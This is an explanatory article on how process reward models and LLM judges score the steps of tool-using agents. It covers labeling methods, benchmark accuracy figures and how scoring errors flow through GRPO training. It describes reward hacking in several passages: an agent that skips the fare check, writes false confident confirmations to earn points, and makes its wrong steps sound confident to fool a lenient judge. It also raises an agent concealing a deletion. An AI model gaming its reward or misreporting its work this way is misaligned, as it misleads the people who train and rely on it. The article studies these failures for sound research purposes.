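# Limits of external reward models for step-level supervision of LLM agents: bias, hallucination and reward hacking

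## How an external reward model scores the steps of an agent

A large language model (LLM) works as an agent when it pursues a task over many turns, calling tools such as search engines, databases or payment systems and reading the results before choosing its next step. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A simple program can sometimes check the final result, but it can rarely judge whether an intermediate step was sensible. Some developers therefore use a second learned model, separate from the agent, to score the steps and provide the reward. This is called an external reward model, and one that scores individual steps is a process reward model (PRM). Its scores contain errors, so the agent is also trained on those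 errors.

### The agent loop and a refund

The usual agent design goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a language model to alternate written thoughts with actions. Each action returned an observation from the environment, which the model read before writing its next thought. One turn of this loop (reasoning, tool call and returned result) is a step, and the whole sequence from task to final answer is a trajectory. The policy is the model under training, seen as a rule for choosing the next step.

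Take an invented case. A customer writes to an airline's agent asking for a refund, and adds that the ticket has a refundable fare. The agent takes four steps:

1. It looks up the booking. The system returns the passenger, the flight and the price, but the fare conditions sit behind a separate tool.
2. It reasons that the fare is refundable, because the customer wrote so, and asks the customer to confirm the refund. It never calls the fare tool.
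3. It issues the refund, and the payment system accepts the call.
4. It reports success.

The fare was non-refundable.

The case is invented but plausible. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in settings that include an airline. More than 24 hours after booking, the airline's rules let the agent cancel an economy ticket only if the airline itself cancelled the flight, or if the customer bought travel insurance and meets its conditions. The booking software does not enforce these rules, so the agent has to check them before it acts.

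### Why the final result gives little guidance

An outcome reward is a single score for the final result. In *τ-bench*, a program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one correct end state, checks that the agent's replies contained the required information, and returns 1 or 0. The refund example would get 0. Common training algorithms then apply that score to everything the agent wrote, including the booking lookup, which did not cause the failure.

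A single score for a whole trajectory becomes less informative as the trajectory gets longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods assign credit, puts agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns. It cites one software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). When one wrong tool call at turn 3 lowers the score, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

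The opposite mistake is to reward faulty steps because the outcome is correct. If the customer had been right about the fare, the same four steps would have left the database in the correct state and earned a reward of 1, and training would have reinforced the habit of taking a customer's word. Yao, Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may not be enough to establish that an episode was successful, since an agent can issue a return without the explicit confirmation that the policy document requires. In the *ReAct* experiments, a manual check of sampled trajectories with correct answers found invented reasoning or facts in 6% of those that used tools and 14% of those that did not.

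*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) can be used to estimate how often each mistake happens. Human experts labeled 8,509 steps in 1,000 tool-using trajectories from four sets of tasks. Depending on the task set, between 25.5% and 64.3% of the steps in failed trajectories were correct, and between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful ones were incorrect. On the customer-service tasks, which most resemble the refund, the figures were 47.3% and 8.0%. Given the number and average length of those trajectories, this works out to roughly 930 correct steps in failures and 130 incorrect steps in successes. So for these agents, an outcome reward mostly errs by punishing correct steps.

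A process reward is meant to fix this by scoring each step separately. But it measures something different from the outcome reward, and *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the two signals apart. An agent can do everything right and still leave a customer without a refund if the payment system is down. A signal that combines effort and result will give that agent too low a score, or give too high a score to an agent that was active but achieved little.

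### What goes into the model and what comes out

The plainest external reward model is a classifier. In the notation of Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, slightly simplified, it computes

score of step t = σ( f(task, steps 1 to t) )

where f is a network that outputs one number and σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. In practice f is usually a language model whose word-predicting output layer the developers have replaced. They train it on steps that already carry a label, good or bad, with a loss that grows as the model puts more confidence in the wrong label. The Tool-call Reward Model of Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, is an instance: its training labels count a tool call as good only if the call was both necessary and well executed.

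An estimator of later success can have exactly the same architecture but learns to predict something different. In *AgentPRM* (2025), it predicts the policy's expected success after taking a given action in a given situation and continuing from there. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses a similar quantity, the probability that the final answer will be correct given the task and the steps so far. Transcripts don't show such probabilities, so developers commonly estimate them by continuing from the step several times and counting successes. The resulting estimate is called a Monte Carlo label.

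A pairwise chooser takes two candidate steps, u and v, and returns the probability that u is better, σ( f(u) − f(v) ), where f is the raw value the model gives a step. The probability depends only on the difference between the raw values, so 2 and 1 give the same preference, about 73%, as 12 and 11. Such a model can rank two ways of handling the refund, but its preference doesn't show when both are against the rules.

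The last form is an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade steps, often after writing a critique. When it writes one, the score depends on the critique as well as the task and the steps. Developers often extract the score by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" after the critique. A critique lets a person inspect the grounds for a score, but it requires more computation and can introduce false statements. Many judges use a rubric, an explicit list of criteria. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, warn that a rubric that misses an important requirement can produce a misleading reward even when the feedback is fluent. For example, if the airline's rubric covers politeness, the right booking and a resolved request but omits the fare check, the judge would give the refund a high score.

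The forms also differ in how much of the trajectory the model receives. A PRM that scores steps as they appear has only the steps so far. The judge in *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a system for mathematical reasoning, also receives the rest of the solution and the reference answer. Neither would receive the airline's fare conditions, because no step in the trajectory fetched them. The transcript can show that the agent did not check the fare, but not whether the customer was right. Zhang extends this limit to any method that uses only the recorded text, actions and rewards. Such a method cannot distinguish two situations with identical records, even if the same action helps in one and harms in the other. He therefore treats the scores of PRMs and judges as proxies for an action's real contribution until someone calibrates them against actual continuations or interventions.

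### What "good" means

The literature uses "good step" in at least three senses: a step that is correct, one that is useful, or one that makes success likely. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) specifies that it means correctness, since other work uses "PRM" for a model that predicts eventual success. Whether the refund is a good step depends on the sense used. The probabilities below are invented, and "success" means that the airline's records end up as its rules require.

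| Step | Correct? | Useful? | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the booking | Yes | Yes | 0.30 |
| Accepts the customer's claim | No, nothing supports it | No, it settles nothing | 0.05 |
| Issues the refund | Valid call, false premise | No, it does harm | 0 |
| Reports success | True that the money went out, false that the case is settled | No | 0 |

The lookup in the first row scores only 0.30, even though it was done correctly. If this policy goes on to check the fare only three times in ten, 0.30 is the correct estimate of success at that point, and the same lookup would score higher under a better policy. Liu and colleagues write in their survey that a logically correct step is not necessarily more likely to lead to a correct answer. The scores also depend on how success is tested. If the test were whether the customer was satisfied, the chance of success would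 rise with every step and approach 1 at the refund.

After an agent makes an error, it can be hard to judge whether later steps are correct. The refund call in step 3 could be an error or a correct execution of an erroneous plan. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* marks only the position of the first error, because correctness may become ambiguous after it. Fan and colleagues instead label every step: +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. They also label every step that depends on an error −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves to an unrelated subtask. Under this rule, the steps in the refund example would score +1, −1, −1, −1.

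Other designs combine these senses in a single score and weight them differently. In *SCOPE-RL*, the judge sorts the steps of correct solutions into five categories. The penalty is 0.40 for invalid reasoning and between 0.05 and 0.25 for steps that are correct but contribute little. Whether a judge's score is accurate therefore depends on what it is meant to measure. A score of 0.30 on the booking lookup is accurate if the judge estimates the chance of success, but badly wrong if it classifies steps as correct or incorrect.

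### From a score to a changed agent

A score affects the agent through a short chain of arithmetic. The step scores combine into a reward for the trajectory, the algorithm turns rewards into advantages, and the advantages set the direction and size of the update. An advantage measures how much better an attempt did than expected. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes, "expected" means the average of several attempts at the same task:

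advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the refund request. The table works out the advantages twice, once from an outcome reward and once from the average step score of a lenient LLM judge. (The standard deviation here divides by four, the number of attempts.)

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Advantage | Average step score | Advantage |
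|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: checks the fare, declines the refund | 1 | +1.73 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B: the refund example | 0 | −0.58 | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| C: hands over to a human without checking | 0 | −0.58 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D: reads that the fare is non-refundable, refunds anyway | 0 | −0.58 | 0.3 | −1.41 |

The outcome reward distinguishes the right attempt from the others but gives B, C and D the same score. The judge scored B's four steps 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.9. Three of those scores are false positives, meaning that the reward model scored wrong or harmful steps as good. The update then makes the text of attempt B more likely and that of D less likely, and leaves the probability of the correct refusal unchanged. If the judge had scored B's steps 1, 0, 0 and 0, B's average would have been 0.25, its advantage −1.15, and A's advantage +0.99.

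Because the formula subtracts the group mean, a judge that adds the same 0.1 to all four averages changes nothing. A judge does harm when it is more generous to some attempts than to others. Step scores are appealing partly because outcome rewards provide no learning signal when all four attempts fail, since every reward then equals the mean. In *TRCA* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, step-level rewards become the main learning signal in that situation.

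*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that keeps the step scores separate. It normalises each step score against all the step scores in the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. If the group's step scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, accurate scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the refund become +1, −1, −1 and −1. The sums, from the first step to the last, are −2, −3, −2 and −1. The lookup was a correct step, but it still gets a negative value because its sum includes the scores of the later steps. It is credited properly only across many attempts, in some of which the agent looks up the booking and then proceeds correctly.

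Nothing in this chain checks whether a score was right. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that existing algorithms rely fully on the reward signal, although no one can ensure that it is always reliable.

### Bias, hallucination and reward hacking

Bias is a systematic error that shifts the score in the same direction whenever some feature is present. For example, a biased judge might add 0.2 to any step that contains a confident confirmation. Errors that scatter evenly in both directions are noise, which tends to average out over many attempts.

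A reward model hallucinates when it bases a score on a claim that the trajectory or the environment does not support. The judge may make up the claim itself, for example by writing in its critique that the agent verified the fare when no such tool call exists. It may also accept an unsupported claim from the agent or the customer. A classifier writes no critique, so its hallucinations show only indirectly, for instance when its score rises because the text mentions a check that never took place. A hallucination that recurs under the same conditions is also a source of bias.

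In reward hacking, the policy learns to produce whatever triggers the reward model's errors, which raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The airline's agent might stop calling the fare tool and write "I have confirmed that this fare is refundable" in every case, because the sentence earns points. Researchers can measure bias and hallucination on a fixed set of recorded trajectories, but reward hacking occurs only during training, and training changes the trajectories that the reward model has to score. A judge that wrongly approves one refund in fifty looks accurate on the recordings, but if each of those wrongly approved refunds earns an advantage like attempt B's, their share will grow as training continues.

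## Where step labels come from and what errors they carry

Many of a reward model's errors come from its training labels, which mark thousands of steps as good or bad. Developers have produced these labels using human annotators, repeated continuations from each step, and stronger language models. A prompted LLM judge needs no such labels, but developers often use one to label training data for a smaller, cheaper model, which then learns the judge's mistakes.

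### Human annotation

The best-known set of human step labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It covers about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions to math problems. Labelers marked a step neutral if it was reasonable, correct and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. OpenAI gave them the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them toward one path.

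In the first phase, many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress. For the second phase, the team generated whole solutions beforehand, and labelers stopped at the first negative step in each. Those labels therefore don't cover what a solver does after a mistake. This omission matters little in mathematics, but it matters more for agents. An agent that has wrongly issued a refund still has to decide, for example, whether to report the mistake.

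Tool use makes annotation harder. Fan and colleagues required annotators to have a computer science degree and a year's experience with language models, and to pass a proficiency test. In pilot studies, they still found a lot of ambiguity on tasks with complex tool use, so they gave annotators the official solutions and draft labels from three LLMs, the kind of help that the PRM800K team had partly withheld. Two annotators labeled each trajectory and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.767. The shared hints may have raised their agreement. The dataset is about a hundredth of the size of PRM800K and is used to test reward models rather than train them.

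### Labels from repeated continuation

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses Monte Carlo labels instead of human annotation. These labels score a step by how often continuations from it succeed. A language model called the completer writes the continuations, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The hard rule labels a step good if at least one continuation succeeds, while the soft rule uses the fraction that succeed as the label.

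Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, describes how AgentPRM applies the idea to agents. The policy makes many complete attempts, or rollouts, at the same tasks. The target for taking action a in situation s is the average discounted return over the n rollouts that pass through that pair:

target(s, a) = (1/n) × Σ over those rollouts of ( r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + … )

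Here s is the history so far, t is the turn at which the action occurs, and r is the reward at each turn, which is usually zero until the task ends. The discount factor γ, typically a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Take the booking lookup from the refund example, and suppose that ten rollouts pass through it. Three of them go on to check the fare and correctly decline the refund, two turns after the lookup. With γ = 0.95 the target is 3 × 0.95² / 10, or 0.27. Choudhury then scales the targets to lie between 0 and 1 and trains the reward model with a soft cross-entropy loss:

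loss = −[ target × log(score) + (1 − target) × log(1 − score) ]

This loss is smallest when the score equals the target. For a target of 0.3, the loss is 0.61 at a score of 0.3 and 1.64 at a score of 0.9.

Averaging over many rollouts gives an informative target, but many pairs don't appear in enough rollouts for this. If only one rollout passes through a pair, the target is that rollout's discounted result, which is no better than an outcome reward. Choudhury reports that far more situations occur once than repeatedly, and that targets from 10,000 rollouts were noisy enough to destabilise training. One remedy was to mix in the advantages of an older reference policy, estimated from 70,000 rollouts.

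Even a perfectly estimated Monte Carlo label measures how likely the policy that made the rollouts is to succeed from a step, not whether the step is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that these labels therefore turn a process reward model into a value model, which predicts future success.

The prediction also becomes outdated as the policy changes. If training teaches the airline's agent to check the fare nine times in ten, the target of 0.27 for the lookup is far too low, although the lookup hasn't changed. AgentPRM therefore collects new rollouts and retrains the reward model in every round. It also penalises the policy for moving far from the version that produced the latest rollouts, because the scores become less accurate as the two diverge. The labels in *Math-Shepherd* describe a different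 model from the ones being trained, because LLemma-7B was the completer and the policies were LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels, and that a completer that had not trained on the questions gave much worse ones.

### How often the labels are wrong

The hard rule is easy to check with arithmetic. Suppose an agent takes a wrong step but recovers from it 20% of the time. Elsewhere it takes a sound step, but the rest of the task is hard and it succeeds only 30% of the time. With four continuations, the wrong step counts as good unless all four fail, so the probability is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The sound step counts as bad if all four fail, which has probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. Other rules distribute the errors differently:

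| A step counts as good if | Wrong step counts as good | Sound step counts as bad |
|---|---|---|
| any of 4 continuations succeeds | 59% | 24% |
| any of 8 succeeds | 83% | 6% |
| at least 2 of 4 succeed | 18% | 65% |
| at least 4 of 8 succeed | 6% | 81% |

More continuations give a better estimate of the success rate, but the success rate does not measure whether a step is sound. With enough continuations, a 25% cut-off would separate these two steps, but only because the sound one happens to have the higher rate. A wrong step in a simple task can easily have a higher rate than a sound step in a hard one.

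How often the labels are wrong also depends on the proportion of sound steps. If 80% of steps are sound and every step behaves like one of these two, under the any-of-four rule 16% of the steps marked good are wrong and 70% of the steps marked bad are sound.

Real labels can be more accurate than that. Wang and colleagues hand-labeled 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard rule agreed with the hand labels 86% of the time. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which they attributed to false positives, consistent with the table. They still used eight continuations for their training set. Grade-school problems are a favorable case because a strong completer will rarely fail four times in a row from a correct step.

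Zhang and colleagues used eight continuations and raised the threshold for counting a step as good from 1/8 to 7/8. Their reward models got worse as the threshold rose, and they recommend counting a step as bad only if every continuation fails. In their data, discarding sound steps apparently hurt more than admitting wrong ones.

Another option is to compare the success rate after a step with the rate just before it, so that a sound step isn't penalized for the task's difficulty. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) does this for a model that writes software tests. Human reviewers corrected 46 of 450 labels (10.2%). They reviewed existing labels rather than labeling from scratch, so the true disagreement may be larger.

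### Monte Carlo, LLM and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on labels from all three sources and tested them on ProcessBench and in a best-of-8 test. In ProcessBench, the model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or confirm that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. In the best-of-8 test, the model picks one of eight solutions and is scored only on whether the final answer is correct.

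| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| LLM (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct), same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels did best at finding errors, with the fewest examples. The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the source of the labels. The LLM's labels scored higher overall, although the Monte Carlo labels did better on GSM8K, with 74.0 against 60.9. On the harder OlympiadBench, the Monte Carlo labels scored 19.4 against 39.4, and the model trained on them accepted only 41.3% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 97.1% for the model trained on the LLM's labels. This would be expected if completers often fail on hard problems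 and sound steps get bad labels as a result.

The best-of-8 column nearly reverses the order, though the differences are small and none of the four models beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. A reward model loses nothing in best-of-8 for accepting such solutions and can lose points for correctly rejecting them. Wang and colleagues reported that their automatic labels outperformed PRM800K, but they tested this by selecting among finished solutions, so their result is weaker evidence about how well the labels identify faulty steps. ProcessBench is more relevant for supervising individual steps.

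### Labels written by a stronger model

For tool use, Ma and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, write the labels for their Tool-call Reward Model. DeepSeek-R1 first answered questions with a search tool. It then received each complete trajectory again and gave every tool call two binary verdicts with a short justification. Necessity is 1 if the call contributed real progress, and quality is 1 if its arguments were sound. The label is their product:

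label = necessity × quality

A well-phrased search for something the agent already knows therefore gets 0, and so does a necessary search with a muddled query. The instructions give quality 0 even to a slightly ambiguous query that will probably still return useful results. In one published example, a program that multiplies four small numbers counts as unnecessary because the calculation is easy to do by hand. These labels reflect a preference for sparing tool use as well as a judgment of correctness.

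The labeler also has more information than the model its labels train. DeepSeek-R1 labels each call using the whole trajectory, including later steps, while the Tool-call Reward Model scores a call as soon as the tool's output arrives. If the same call proves useful in one trajectory and useless in another, the smaller model receives different labels for the same input and can at best predict their average.

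The rule labels only calls the agent made, so a call it should have made but didn't gets no label. In the refund example, the lookup would get 1. The step in which the agent takes the customer's word would get no label because it contains no tool call. The refund call might well get 1, since the customer asked for it and its arguments are valid, unless the labeler notices that nobody checked the fare.

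Human annotators checked 100 of these trajectories and found 89% of the necessity verdicts and 89% of the quality verdicts accurate. Ma and colleagues don't give the accuracy of the product of the two verdicts, but it must be at least 78%, because errors in 11% of the verdicts on each criterion can affect at most 22% of the products. A panel of three LLMs judged 86% of the necessity verdicts and 75% of the quality verdicts accurate, but the panel included DeepSeek-R1 itself, so that check isn't fully independent.

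The reliability of such labels depends heavily on the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) used the reasoning model QwQ-32B to label the steps of a system that searches for documents and answers questions. The research team checked 50 trajectories and agreed with 84% of the labels. In a second audit, a frontier model's agreement with the labels (kappa) was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, which is barely above chance. The paper attributes the low agreement on reasoning steps to the subjectivity of judging whether a thought adds useful information, and notes that these steps made up only 10% of the audit. But agents reason at almost every turn, and the refund went wrong in a reasoning step. In Fan and colleagues' benchmark, where humans settled the label of every step, three strong LLMs matched the human labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps.

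### How the errors reach the trained model

Training treats every label as true. With enough data, a reward model trained on the any-of-four labels above would learn to score the wrong step 0.59 and the sound step 0.76, because that is how often each is labeled good. The scores are inaccurate, but the ranking is still right. If the wrong step instead occurs in an easier task, where the agent recovers 60% of the time, it is labeled good with probability 0.97, and the model learns to rank it above the sound step. More training data of the same kind would only reinforce this error.

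An LLM labeler's biases also carry over to the reward model. If the labeler regularly accepts a customer's claim as evidence, the reward model learns to do the same. The error also becomes harder to find, because DeepSeek-R1 explained each label in words, while the Tool-call Reward Model is trained on the binary label and returns only a number.

Zhang and colleagues measured this inheritance directly. They took the ProcessBench solutions that reach a correct answer through a faulty step, which Monte Carlo labels tend to get wrong. A model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error in 3.8% of them on average, while the same base model trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%, about ten times as many. The two training sets also contain different problems and solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

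Training a smaller model on an LLM's labels also loses some accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted to judge solutions, while the 7-billion-parameter model trained on its labels scored 46.5. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only the solutions for which the LLM and the Monte Carlo labels placed the error at the same step. This kept about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it roughly matched one trained on all the LLM labels. The 7-billion-parameter model they eventually released, trained with this filter, scored 73.5, which shows that a model can be well above its labeler in accuracy. The filter works because the two sources make different mistakes, but it depends on known answers and continuations that are easy to generate, and both are scarcer in tool use.

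### What is harder in tool use

A developer can continue a mathematical solution eight times just by generating more text, but continuing eight times from the moment before a refund requires eight copies of the airline's database in the same state. Simulators can provide these copies, unlike live payment systems. Choudhury adds that agents' environments respond in unknown and partly random ways, so nobody can list the future states in advance. AgentPRM avoids restarting from intermediate states by running whole attempts and pooling those that happen to reach the same state.

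The hard rule also handles irreversible actions poorly. Suppose a careless command deletes essential files half the time, and the agent succeeds whenever the files survive. At least one of four continuations succeeds with probability 94%, so the rule almost always labels the command good. An averaged target would be about 0.5, which at least reflects the risk. Once the files are gone, both kinds of label fail, because no continuation can succeed and every later step gets 0, whether the agent conceals the deletion or reports it. Human annotators can tell concealing from reporting, and the criteria of Fan and colleagues give +1 to a step that identifies an earlier error and takes appropriate corrective action.

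Exploratory steps are hard to label because their value may show only later. An agent often doesn't know which page holds the information or what a tool will accept, so it has to try things out. Fan and colleagues created their neutral label for such steps, so a valid web address that returns an error counts as 0 rather than −1. The Tool-call Reward Model has only two labels, and its labeler has access to the search's outcome. A reasonable search that found nothing can easily look unnecessary in hindsight, even if it ruled out a possibility the agent had to check. Long trajectories make this worse, since a step's benefit may come dozens of turns later. Ma and colleagues truncated their trajectories, partly to reduce judge bias, and acknowledge that they have not fully solved supervision for very long ones.

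There are often several good ways to do a task, but the labels may cover only one. An agent could check the fare before or after looking up the passenger's details, but labels made by comparing steps with a reference solution penalize whichever order the reference didn't use. Wang and colleagues tested two older methods of this type on their hand-labeled mathematics steps. Marking a step correct when it followed from a reference step was 61.3% or 75.6% accurate, depending on the model that made the comparison, and matching numbers against the reference was 75.0% accurate. Monte Carlo labels from a 13-billion-parameter completer were 85.0% accurate.

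Demonstrations can introduce the same error. Choudhury's second method, InversePRM, learns from an expert's trajectories instead of outcome rewards. It labels the expert's transitions 1 and the policy's own transitions 0. As the policy improves, more of the steps labeled 0 are good.

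## Systematic bias in step scores for tool use

A reward model can be better or worse than the labels it was trained on, so to find its errors, researchers have to compare its scores with careful human labels on steps that agents actually took. Fan and colleagues built *AgentProcessBench* for this purpose. Its 200 tasks are drawn equally from four sets: questions that need several documents (HotpotQA), open-ended web research (GAIA), multi-turn tool calls (BFCL) and customer-service conversations (τ²-Bench). Five models of very different strength, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted every task, which produced the 1,000 trajectories and 8,509 labeled steps described earlier.

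### How well judges label steps and find the first error

Fan and colleagues gave 20 language models the complete trajectories and had each model label every step +1, 0 or −1. The instructions resembled the annotators' rules, including the rule that later steps that depend on an error also get −1. Step accuracy is the share of steps on which the model's label matches the annotators' label. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the model and the annotators give their first −1 to the same step, or in which neither gives any step −1.

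The two measures can differ sharply. The human labels for the refund example would be +1, −1, −1, −1. A judge that flags no error until the refund is issued would give +1, +1, −1, −1. It agrees on three steps out of four but misses the first error, and training on its labels would reinforce the step in which the agent took the customer's word. In one of the benchmark's published trajectories, an agent makes the same mistake by accepting a user's claim without calling a tool to check it.

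| Judge | Step accuracy (%) | First-error accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, minimal reasoning | 78.3 | 55.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 72.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.3 | 37.5 |

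Step accuracy needs a baseline because most steps are correct. The benchmark's label shares and trajectory lengths imply that roughly 63% of all steps are correct, 5% neutral and 32% wrong. A judge that gave every step +1 would therefore score about 63%, higher than eight of the eleven smaller open-source models. Agreement between human annotators sets a practical ceiling. When a separate group relabeled 100 trajectories without seeing any LLM's draft labels, they agreed with the original labels on 84.06% of steps, and the best judge's accuracy is not far below that.

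First-error accuracy is much lower than step accuracy. In about a third of the trajectories, even the best judge missed the first error, put it in the wrong place or reported an error where there was none. On the longest quarter of trajectories in each task set, the judges' step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and their first-error accuracy by 11 to 22. In HotpotQA and GAIA, the first error is often in the first step, typically an invalid tool call. In customer service it tends to come late, when the agent breaks a policy rule or misreads a new request, so the judge has to search a long conversation to find it.

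### Too many steps marked correct

Fan and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking both gave +1 too often, to wrong steps as well as neutral ones. The bias was stronger in the Qwen model, and the resulting false positives were the main reason for its lower accuracy. Typical oversights included small factual errors buried in long text, policy violations, and failed actions that the agent repeated without changing its approach. A judge can also accept the agent's own account of what it did (see the next section).

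Neutral steps, whose value often becomes clear only later, were the hardest to label, and the judges mostly labeled them as good. Only about one step in twenty is neutral, so these mistakes barely affect step accuracy. They matter more when the labels are used as rewards, because giving an agent +1 for restating its plan encourages it to keep doing so.

Some of the leniency may come from the judges' prompt. One rule gives +1 when the agent carries out a specific user instruction, even if this departs from the overall objective. Another gives −1 for any policy violation. Both rules would apply to the refund call.

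Judges can also be too strict. On BFCL, where about 77% of steps are correct, GPT-5.2 with reasoning matched the human labels on only 64.9% of steps. Even if it mislabeled every neutral and wrong step, it must also have marked down at least about 15% of the correct ones. Fan and colleagues describe a tendency for judges to "overthink" by imposing constraints that the task doesn't contain.

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026) found that LLM judges were often too strict. Open-weight LLMs flagged errors step by step in customer-service and data-science trajectories, and human annotators rejected 287 of the 1,131 flags (25%). They rejected 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's flags at low reasoning effort and 16% at high effort. The prompt told the judges to report any error, including inefficiency, which probably made them stricter. Because the annotators reviewed only flagged steps, the study didn't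 measure how many wrong steps the judges missed. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the judge, the prompt and the task, so a developer can't correct it by subtracting a constant.

### What an 81% judge does to the reward

Suppose that 30% of an agent's steps are wrong, and that a judge passes 90% of the right steps and 40% of the wrong ones. A passed step earns a reward of 1 and any other step 0. Out of 100 steps:

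| | Right steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | 63 | 12 |
| Not rewarded | 7 | 18 |

This judge is correct on 81 steps, close to the step accuracy of the best judge in *AgentProcessBench*. The share of steps that are wrong, 30%, is also close to the benchmark's 32%. Yet 12 of the 75 steps the judge rewards, or 16%, are wrong. A perfect judge would give right steps an average reward of 1 and wrong steps an average of 0. This judge's averages are 0.9 and 0.4, so the gap is 0.5 instead of 1.

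The 16% depends heavily on how often the agent errs. With the same gap of 0.5, a third of the steps that this judge rewards would be wrong in GAIA, where about half of all steps are wrong, and about a tenth would be wrong in BFCL.

If this judge's errors are random, meaning that a wrong step passes with probability 0.4 whatever the agent writes or does, they mainly slow learning down. Right steps still earn more on average than any kind of wrong step, so training pushes the agent in the right direction, but more weakly, even after the rewards are normalized. A perfect judge would separate right from wrong steps by 2.18 standard deviations of the reward, while this judge separates them by 1.15. If it scores one right step and one wrong step, the right one gets the higher reward 54% of the time, the two tie 42% of the time, and the wrong one gets it 4% of the time, which averages out over many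 attempts.

Now suppose the judge passes the 12 wrong steps because they include a confident confirmation, and rejects every wrong step without one. On recorded trajectories, accuracy is still 81%, 16% of rewarded steps are still wrong, and the gap is still 0.5. But a wrong step with a confident confirmation now earns 1, while a right step earns 0.9 on average. If the agent learns to add a confident confirmation to all its wrong steps, all 30 pass. Then 32% of rewarded steps are wrong, and the gap becomes −0.1, so training favors wrong steps over right ones.

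A weaker bias can also do damage. If confident wrong steps passed only 80% of the time, right steps would still earn more reward. However, GRPO compares only the attempts the agent makes, so an agent that rarely finds the right step would mostly learn to make its mistakes confidently.

Real judges are unlikely to make errors at random, as a weighted coin would. Fan and colleagues ran the non-reasoning judges with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next word, so an identical trajectory would get the same label each time. If that label were wrong, more attempts of the same kind wouldn't average the error away. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which covers LLM judges in general, says they depart from their criteria "in predictable and structured ways", for example by favoring an authoritative tone.

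### Where step judgments helped

Imperfect step labels can still be useful. Fan and colleagues took a set of GAIA questions and had judges choose among eight attempts at each. One method took the first attempt the judge predicted would succeed. Others took the attempt with the most +1 steps or the highest share of them. A two-stage method filtered the attempts by predicted outcome, then used the step labels to choose among those that remained. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the chosen attempt had the right answer.

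| Judge | Outcome only | Outcome, then steps | Highest share of +1 steps | Most +1 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 56.6 | 64.2 | 54.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 45.3 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7 | 43.4 | 47.2 | 41.5 |

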